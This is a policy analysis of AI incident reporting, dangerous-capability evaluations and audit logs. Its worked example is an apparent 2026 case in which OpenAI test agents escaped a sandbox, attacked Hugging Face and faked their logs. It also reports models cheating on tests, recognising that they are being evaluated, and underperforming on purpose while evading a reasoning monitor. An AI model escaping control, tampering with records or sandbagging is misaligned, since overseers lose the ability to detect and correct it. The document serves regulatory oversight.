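Penalties are modest. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both apply these penalties only to large frontier developers, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under either act for failing to.

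### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find answers to the test.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's staff began investigating after an alert on 19 July about unusual activity inside the company's own network. They linked the two cases on 20 July and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced its role the next day. The table shows when each reporting deadline would have fallen if the breach had qualified and the New York and Illinois laws had already been in force.

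| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline if discovery was on 20 July | Deadline if discovery was on 27 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | 23 July | 30 June |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July | 2 July |
| California | 15 days | 4 August | 12 July |

OpenAI's public statement came before every deadline if the count starts on 20 July. But a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents in the same type of evaluation. The agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission a month before that alert. OpenAI took the compromised service offline after another alert on 5 July,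 but resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

If the June event had been reportable, New York's deadline would have fallen 11 days before the break-in. An official who received the notice might have done nothing with it, but someone at OpenAI would still have had to write down what had happened and get a manager or lawyer to approve the text. The company's technical report says the leaders who handled the July alert did not see the importance of the agents' messages, and a written notice could have made that importance harder to miss.

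The breach also shows that a reporting deadline that starts on discovery doesn't press a company to discover incidents sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company already monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its work, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

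### Did the breach qualify?

OpenAI's account mentions no injury and no theft of weights, which rules out every category except deception. That category has three parts.

The agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. At that time, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence of deception is stronger now. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, an outside investigation in August, whose scope OpenAI limited, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

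The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute's wording better.

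Finally, the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest requirement to meet. The financial damage was limited, nobody was hurt, and most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm to some degree. But the statute's list of catastrophic scenarios includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control. The breach resembled both, but on a smaller scale. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and said that its models' capabilities made loss-of-control incidents possible. However, it published that assessment on 26 August, 22 days after California's deadline would have passed.

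A competent lawyer could have argued either side of whether the breach had to be reported. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), said it "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable, because AI companies also suffer ordinary hacking, and an emergency office has little use for a report of every stolen password. But in this case a developer's own models had attacked another company, which is much closer to the danger the law addresses.

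Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards. None of these incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### Conclusions before facts

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the state laws make developers reach conclusions that a report should help officials reach. A developer has to explain on the form why the event qualifies, so it must first decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen. Officials would need to know how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long the breach went unnoticed and whether anything similar had happened before. Investigators may need weeks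 to answer these questions. Until then, a developer that doubts whether the event qualifies has a legal excuse not to report it.

They would instead require reports of information likely to change officials' or the public's understanding of the risks. Examples include unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and failures of safeguards. Where a full report would distract staff from containing the problem, the law could require only a short notice at first. Drug regulators already accept reports before anyone has established the cause.

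A low reporting threshold could flood the recipient, because AI models often misbehave. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt counted, one large developer could probably file thousands of reports a week, and officials would have little chance of noticing an important one. Arnold and Llerena's test is also vague, because staff at different companies will disagree about what is unexpected.

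Still, AI developers have much weaker incentives to over-report than banks do. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that California would discover an unreported incident and impose the maximum fine. The expected fine for not reporting is then $100,000, and reporting its own conduct could easily cost the developer more than that if the report led to an investigation.

The lawsuit that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November will probably make other developers more cautious, because the complaint includes a figure that OpenAI gave to the state. According to Smalley, it alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The suit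 relies on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, not on the incident-reporting duty, and no court has ruled on the claims.

Aviation offers one remedy. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from American pilots and others since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar rule for AI could protect a company from fines based on its own timely report while leaving it liable for the harm.

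### How many alerts would there be?

Whether reporting is manageable depends mainly on what a company has to report. Suppose a chatbot handles a billion interactions a day, and monitoring software wrongly flags 0.01% of them as dangerous. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, so the volume is realistic, and a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would be very good. The software would still raise

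1,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000 false alerts a day.

At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 16,700 hours a day, or roughly 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. Allowing for weekends and holidays, the company would need about 3,500 employees. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would need about 35,000.

Nearly all that work would go on harmless conversations. If 100 interactions a day were dangerous and the software caught every one, only about one alert in 1,000 would flag a dangerous interaction. By comparison, the large American banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed one suspicious activity report (SAR) for every 25 alerts.

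A second AI model could read the alerts first. If it forwarded 1% of them, about 21 people would be needed to review the resulting 1,000 a day. Checking a random 1% of the alerts it dismissed would take about 21 more. This would be affordable, but the two models might miss the same things, especially if one company trained both on similar data. The random sample would be unlikely to reveal a rare failure quickly.

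Alerts from internal tests are fewer but more urgent. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is much stricter than any legal deadline. Each false positive could halt research, so managers will be under pressure to make the monitors less sensitive.

An authority that received only confirmed events would need far fewer staff than one that received every alert. Suppose ten companies each confirmed 80 losses of control a year, a figure borrowed from California's complaint, and a specialist spent a week on each. The work would take 32,000 hours, or about 18 full-time staff, whereas reading one company's alerts would take thousands of people. If companies investigate their own alerts first, lawmakers could widen the definition considerably without repeating the banks' experience,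 because the state laws cover so few companies.

### A design borrowed from drug safety

A better reporting duty would begin with facts. The AI equivalent of a drug report's patient, reporter, medicine and reaction could be an affected person or system, a named employee who can answer questions, an identifiable model and a dated event, all of which OpenAI had on 20 July.

The law would also need a list of reportable events that staff can recognise without a legal opinion. It might include:

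- a model entered a system, account or part of a network that nobody had authorised it to use;
- a model's weights left the company's control;
- a person died or suffered serious injury, and someone familiar with the case suspects that the model contributed.

Staff could have applied the first of these to the June alert at OpenAI. Companies would not need to report each blocked attempt and could instead count them by type in a quarterly summary. A decision to pause a model should not trigger a report, because that would give companies a reason not to pause. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a company must report only what its assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, the company is better off doing fewer.

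Companies would then report in stages, sending the four facts within 72 hours, an account of the event and their response within 15 days, and an analysis of the cause within 60 days of resolving the problem. The EU Code already sets the last deadline. The later reports would have to be compulsory, unlike the optional amendments in California and New York, because the first notice would contain so little.

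The rules must also define what counts as a single event. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found the message board that OpenAI's agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A company should file one report covering all of these agents. Hugging Face might file its own report of the same break-in, and officials would need to merge the two, as the European Medicines Agency does when a hospital and a manufacturer report the same patient.

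Researchers have already worked out much of the detail of what to report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* in 2025. It lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), recommend recording the type of incident, the harm, technical data, who was affected and the circumstances. Both proposals would help officials find similar failures at different companies, which would be difficult with the short free-text statement in the state forms.

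In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim (2025) compared reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. They treat a system's purpose as a design choice that affects the others, including whether reporters stay anonymous and what happens after a report. An authority that mainly wants to learn from near misses needs companies to trust it, while one that mainly wants to punish violations needs powers to investigate. California's law doesn't strongly protect companies that report, and it doesn't expressly empower Cal OES to question them.

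### The five tests

*Trigger.* The state definition fails this test because staff cannot establish deception or increased catastrophic risk from the facts available in the first few days. The EU Code does better because a serious cyberattack is easier to recognise. But it might not have covered the whole Hugging Face case, because an internal prototype did most of the damage and the AI Act excludes research and testing on models before they go on the market. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold, also took part, and OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office.

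California officials have said the state can update its law as threats change. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover "critical safety incident", so legislators would have to revise that definition on their own initiative. New York's act includes a section on rulemaking authority, which may allow the state's new office to clarify the reporting duty sooner.

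*Data.* Developers mostly have the evidence they need to report events inside their own systems. OpenAI reconstructed the July breach almost hour by hour, although agents had tampered with some of the logs. Evidence of harm to the public is scattered among users, hospitals and businesses that build products on the model.

In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). This would close a gap in the reporting duty, since a company cannot report an event it never looked for. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier. The thresholds in the current laws would limit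 this problem.

*Form and channel* is the easiest test to pass. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for developers and the public, and New York's form must contain the same four items. A common form for the three states and the EU would depend more on agreement than on technology.

Cal OES must review developers' reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. It does not have to reply to the company or investigate. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and that even lawmakers may receive redacted copies. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without company names, but because so few companies are covered, it may have to omit most of the useful detail to keep them anonymous.

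New York's arrangements are stronger. Large developers will pay the running costs of its new office and must name three contacts for officials. The office will sit inside a financial regulator with experience supervising companies, though it will have to hire people who understand AI. The office will not publish its first summary until 2028.

*Omissions.* Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. Victims and journalists can find such cases because the damage occurs outside the company. When a model breaks into its developer's own network, outsiders will seldom see it, so officials will probably learn of it only if the company reports it or an employee speaks up.

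## Can model evaluations be required and checked?

Model evaluations test for dangerous abilities before anyone uses them, whereas incident reports describe past failures. Governments can require developers to run evaluations, and an inspector can confirm that they did. It is harder to confirm that a developer tested a model well, and no test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### How an evaluation works

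OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and described the tests in a system card, a public document that developers issue with a new model. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one group of tests checked whether the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon.

OpenAI thinks one of a novice's main obstacles is a lack of practical laboratory skill, such as working out why an experiment failed. To test for that skill, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures that they had used in their own labs and that were not available online. For each procedure, they wrote three questions, each describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. The model had to find and correct the mistake in each of the 156 questions.

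Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They may improve the instructions, add tools, allow more reasoning time or use a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. Refusals make a model look less capable than it is, and a determined user may get around them. OpenAI therefore gave Astra two scores, 48.4% counting refusals as wrong answers and 63.5% counting them as right.

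To set a threshold, OpenAI had 12 experts with doctorates answer the same questions and took the group's 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. Astra exceeded it, as well as the thresholds on two of three other tests of lab skill. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" biological capability, the lower of two danger levels in its internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. At that level the company has to maintain safeguards, including blocking dangerous answers and banning some users.

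The scoring rule can decide whether a model exceeds a test's threshold. One of the other tests had 60 multiple-choice questions and a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.3% (38 questions) when refusals were counted as wrong and 90% (54 questions) when they were counted as right. A developer that chose the first rule could have reported a result well below the threshold.

### Astra's "Critical" rating

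Astra's hacking ability led to a more consequential decision. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a general instruction alone.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that tests from the previous few days meant it could not rule out this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on OpenAI's latest models. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold then and restarted on 28 August.

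Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The framework had committed the company to a pause at the Critical level. The Hugging Face breach was also a reason for the training pause, so the case is only partial evidence that a test result can stop a company's work.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks) in which models must turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. But the flaws were old enough that they could have appeared in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one it recalled. OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did much better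 than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The company's experts also had Astra try to break into a browser and an operating system, supervising for safety but giving no hints. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

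An outside tester's results were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the hardest group. According to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results are compatible because the testers used different targets and conditions. But OpenAI's definition depends on the words "many" and "hardened", and a company eager to release the model could have cited Irregular's results to argue that Astra did not meet it. OpenAI read the definition cautiously, but a legal duty also has to work for a company that would not.

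### What the rules require

Neither the EU Code of Practice nor California's law names a test that developers must run. The table compares their main provisions, using the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests | "State-of-the-art" tests for weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, plus open-ended exploration | The developer's own choice, following its published framework |
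| When | Full assessment before release and after material changes; lighter tests during development | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| By whom | A qualified in-house team and, with two exceptions, outside evaluators | The developer, which must disclose how far outsiders took part |
| Report | All relevant results, with at least five random samples from each test, to the AI Office | Public summary of assessments and results |

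The Code is much more specific about evaluation quality. Testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and other researchers should be able to reproduce the results. The developer must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, add a safety margin and proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. The developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

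The developer must send the AI Office the report by the release date, although the Office can accept a short interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The developer must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless their abilities have not changed or a better model is about to replace them. For models on the market before August 2025, the Commission can enforce the underlying duties only from August 2027, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

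Under California's SB 53, large developers must comply with the frameworks they publish and must not make materially false or misleading statements about them, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Because they write these frameworks themselves, a developer that sets vague thresholds will have little to breach. GDPR impact assessments, the nearest precedent, also rely on organisations to judge themselves. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without outside verification the law can be enforced only in fairly blatant cases.

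New York and Illinois also make large developers publish a framework. Illinois's yearly audit will cover compliance with the law's section on frameworks, according to DLA Piper (2026). An auditor could find that a company had skipped a test it had promised to run, but would have less basis for objecting to a poor test run as planned.

### What an inspector can verify

A law can demand that a developer ran a test, that it ran the test competently, or that the result was right.

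An inspector can use dated files, transcripts and records of computing use to verify that a test took place. The main complication is that outside testers often work on a near-final version of the model, as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did with Astra. The inspector would then need to establish what changed between that version and the released one.

Whether an evaluation was run competently can be partly checked, and transcripts are the best evidence. In one biology test, Astra had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many were correct. When OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that earlier versions of the model had worked out the number from a setting whose name included "single_true". The company has retired the test. It also corrected Astra's published scores on a set of health tests 19 days after release, because it had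 set up the evaluation wrongly.

The five random samples that the Code requires would often miss such mistakes. If a flaw affects 5% of transcripts, the chance of seeing it at least once in five samples is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

An inspector would need 59 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more, and probably should routinely, since sending 60 transcripts takes a developer almost no effort.

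An inspector can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability by repeating its attack, but it is harder to confirm that a model lacks one. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do. Yet a developer usually needs a finding that the model lacks the ability to release it with fewer safeguards.

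OpenAI's judgement that Astra is below the Critical level for biology relies heavily on indirect evidence. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests, including predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly (0.528 against a threshold of 0.600) and how mutations change a human protein (0.40 against 0.60). None of the tests involves making a weapon, and OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. For three of the thresholds, it drew partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. This may be the best available approach, but an inspector could check only whether OpenAI had followed it.

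### How reliable are the results?

A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Irregular found that Astra solved nine of ten long hacking scenarios at least once, but its average success rate across the ten was 59%. Either 90% or 59% could be reported as the main result. The 90% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, while the 59% figure is a better guide to what the model will usually do. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five. A law that sets a threshold without fixing the number of attempts lets the developer decide how strict the threshold is.

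The wording of a task can matter even more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

Models also cheat on evaluations. OpenAI planted a second, forbidden route to the answer in the hardest tasks from the type of evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that route in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. A score that includes such runs doesn't measure the intended skill, so testers have to check how the model reached each answer. ExploitGym, the benchmark behind those tasks, now uses a second AI model for this check.

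Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at its highest reasoning setting. The figure was 41.1% at the next setting down, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. This problem mainly affects tests of what a model tends to do, because in a test of what it can do, a model must still find the answers even if it recognises the test.

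However, a model can fail a test on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A drop of the same size on the lab-mistake test would have put Astra's lower score below the threshold. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can underperform deliberately, not that it tends to. But a dishonest developer could give the same instruction, and an inspector who saw only the scores would not know.

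Finally, tests go out of date quickly. OpenAI has retired both benchmarks it used to identify High hacking ability, because recent models score close to the maximum, and is considering retiring two of its four tests of lab skill. It used SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, for the first time in this system card, and Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks when given four attempts at each. If a legislature had written SRE-Bench into a statute, the benchmark would have stopped distinguishing between the best models before the law took effect.

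### Cost, time and access

Evaluators publish more about time and staffing than about money. Setting the human baseline took 12 scientists with doctorates for one of OpenAI's four lab-skill tests and 19 for another. A third test relied on 36 virologists recruited by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which its strongest models use tools, and estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

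The Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. If a separate team of five spent that long on each of the Code's four named risks, the work would take 400 person-days. At an assumed $2,000 per person-day, it would cost about $800,000, excluding computing costs, or 0.16% of the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold. For a company racing to release its model, the four-week delay would probably matter more than the money.

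Outside testers often get much less time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could run tests at high volume on two of them. AISI did not complete its planned tests of how easily monitors could catch Astra while it worked as an agent, and said limited time reduced the depth of its analysis. In some long hacking runs, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing. SecureBio had better access, including to a version of the model that would not refuse requests.

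The Code would help if the AI Office enforced it. It requires developers to give outside evaluators adequate time, information and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and bars developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' test runs without permission. After release, developers may not retaliate against outside evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, by the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, asks for stronger legal protection for evaluators and clearer guidance on their work.

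Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company misconfigured the test and left the model with internet access (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). A law that requires more testing by more companies will also have to require secure test environments.

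### A fixed list or the developer's choice?

A fixed list of tests would let officials compare developers and track progress from one model to the next. It would also stop a company from dropping a test that its new model fails. But if the list were public, developers could train their models on the tests, deliberately or not, and evidence from ExploitBench and SRE-Bench suggests that many tests would lose their value within a year.

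Developers can replace tests much faster than legislators can. OpenAI had its new set of browser flaws ready less than four weeks after first announcing that Astra might be Critical. But because its tests and grading keep changing, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare its current safety scores with those in earlier system cards. Comparing two companies that chose different tests is even harder.

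A better rule would let developers choose the tasks but standardize everything else. The law or its guidance could name the threats, require scores both per attempt and over a set number of attempts, and specify how to count refusals. Developers replacing a test would have to run the old one alongside the new one for one release, as OpenAI did with two biology tests it was retiring. A public body could also give every developer the same small set of secret tasks. AISI has the skills for this, since it wrote a new test for Astra based on recent attacks by AI models on open-source software.

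### The five tests

Staff can easily apply a rule triggered by a release date. Internal use is harder to cover, because a model can be dangerous before it goes on sale. The Code requires the full assessment only before release, with lighter tests during development. California requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. OpenAI's view of Astra changed within a few days in August. A company reporting every three months could have told the state nothing about such a change until November, two months after the model's release.

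Access to data is the strongest point of an evaluation requirement, because the developer holds the model, the transcripts and the scores. Incident reporting, by contrast, often needs information from hospitals or customers. The reporting format is adequate in the EU, where the Code lists what each report must contain. In the United States, a developer can publish its summary inside a system card of any length or layout, so readers have to compare companies by hand.

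The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except any that national security laws require. To check it, the office will need staff who can read hacking transcripts and spot a badly designed biology test. In California, the public gets only summaries. Cal OES must review incident reports but is not required to review the summaries on internal use.

Omissions are the weakest point in checking evaluations. A developer can run ten versions of a test and report only the most reassuring one. The Code requires developers to report all relevant results, but an official who sees only the report cannot tell whether anything is missing. The best safeguard at present is an outside evaluator with its own results. The Code lets evaluators control the publication of their findings, so a developer that left out a bad result would risk being publicly contradicted. However, evaluators who get only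 three days with a model will seldom have much evidence to contradict the developer.

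## Can logs and audit trails be kept and used?

Logs supplement model evaluations by recording what a model did after testing. A company can store logs of its own systems cheaply and make later tampering easy to detect. It is harder to search the logs, control who reads them and delete personal data. Developers also cannot log copies of their models that other people run.

### What the law requires

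Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and major changes to the system, and must support monitoring by its provider and the deployer that uses it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the law lists specific fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as police cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result.

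Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both must keep logs for longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other laws, especially data-protection law, provide otherwise.

| Rule | What a company must keep | How long |
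|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least six months |
| EU Code of Practice | Descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
| EU Code of Practice | Data gathered about serious incidents | Five years |
| California and New York laws | Unredacted versions of published documents | Five years |

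The rules for general-purpose models therefore cover documents about a model and its incidents, but none of them requires a developer to keep a running log of what the model does for its users.

The technical standard meant to detail Article 12 is unfinished. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) sent the draft, *prEN 18229-1*, to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. CEN lists publication for 30 May 2027, six months before Article 12 starts to apply to the first high-risk systems. The draft relies on an international logging standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, which CEN lists for publication two weeks later. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international text had reached its final draft by June 2026.

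Companies that follow a European standard are legally presumed to comply only after the EU's Official Journal cites it. The quality-management standard, the first listed in support of the AI Act in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), was cited about three months after adoption, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. At the same pace, companies would have about three months to adapt their logs to the final text, so most will have to build them from the draft.

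### What a useful record holds

Suppose an employer uses an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, to sort applications for a warehouse job. In March 2028 the agent rejects an applicant. A useful record of the rejection would have seven fields.

| Field | Example | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 10:42:07 | The order of events |
| Model version | Identifier of the exact model and its settings | Whether anyone had tested this version |
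| Instruction | The manager's request for a shortlist of ten, and the CV that the agent read | Whether the agent did what the manager asked |
| Tool called | Applicant database, "change status" | What the agent tried to do |
| Permission used | Recruitment account, valid until 31 March | Whether it had authority to do so |
| Result | Status changed, rejection email sent | What actually happened |
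| Responsible person | The manager who started the task, and anyone who approved the rejection | Who can answer questions |

Two proposals for securing AI agents, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), list most of these fields. Both add the outcome of any automatic rule check, such as a check that a person approved each rejection. According to the second, the software should record each action when it happens, not reconstruct the record when the task ends.

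The instruction field needs the most care, because agents act on what they read as well as on what their users ask. If an applicant hid a sentence in a CV telling the software to rank that person first, an investigator could find the cause only if the log included the CV. When one agent passes work to another, the permission field must show the whole chain of authority at that moment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping such trails coherent. It also recommends recording the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans, which would make each record much longer.

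A log of the software's actions can still miss what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many failures come from unclear roles and poor oversight. In the recruitment example, the log might show only that the manager approved the rejection. If it also showed that the manager had approved 40 rejections within a minute, an investigator could conclude that the manager had not read the applications.

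### Linking actions to tests and releases

Suppose the rejected applicant complains that the software discriminates by age. An inspector could follow the audit trail from the rejection back to the model's training in four steps:

1. The employer's log identifies the model version that rejected the applicant.
2. The developer's release record for that version shows who approved it, when and on what conditions.
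3. The release record leads to the test results, which show whether anyone compared rejection rates by age.
4. The test results lead to the training run and the data behind the model.

The last step relies on ordinary engineering practice. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends giving each dataset and training run a unique identifier so a company can reconstruct how it produced a model.

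The model version is the least reliable part of the record, because developers often update a model without changing its name. The identifier would need to change whenever the developer altered the weights, the standing instructions or the safeguards. An inspector could then check whether the released model was the one that outside evaluators had tested. CEN's draft similarly says that logs should let an authority verify that a system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

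The employer and the developer each hold half of this trail. An employer that records only a product name cannot match its records to the developer's, so the developer would have to send the version identifier with every answer, which is a small change to its software.

### Detecting tampering

Companies under investigation may be tempted to alter their logs, and hackers often try to erase their traces. OpenAI's agents similarly faked some of their traces during the Hugging Face breach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that most agents use a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite.

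A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and in a chain, each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it. This toy version turns each record into a number, adds 31 times the previous fingerprint, divides the total by 997 and uses the remainder as the new fingerprint.

| Record | Number | Fingerprint | Number after tampering | Fingerprint after tampering |
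|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent opens the application | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Agent rejects the applicant | 655 | 466 | 301 | 112 |
| Agent sends the email | 128 | 616 | 128 | 609 |

The second fingerprint comes from 412 × 31 + 655 = 13,427, which leaves a remainder of 466. When someone later changes the second record, the last fingerprint becomes 609, even though the third record is unchanged. Anyone could find two records with the same fingerprint in this toy version, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

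A person who controls the whole log could still change one record and recalculate every fingerprint after it. The company therefore has to send its latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. If an auditor already holds 616, a log that ends in 609 must have changed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes using a blockchain, a shared public ledger, for this, but emailing the fingerprints to an auditor might be enough. A SHA-256 fingerprint is 32 bytes, so a year of hourly fingerprints would take up about 280 kilobytes.

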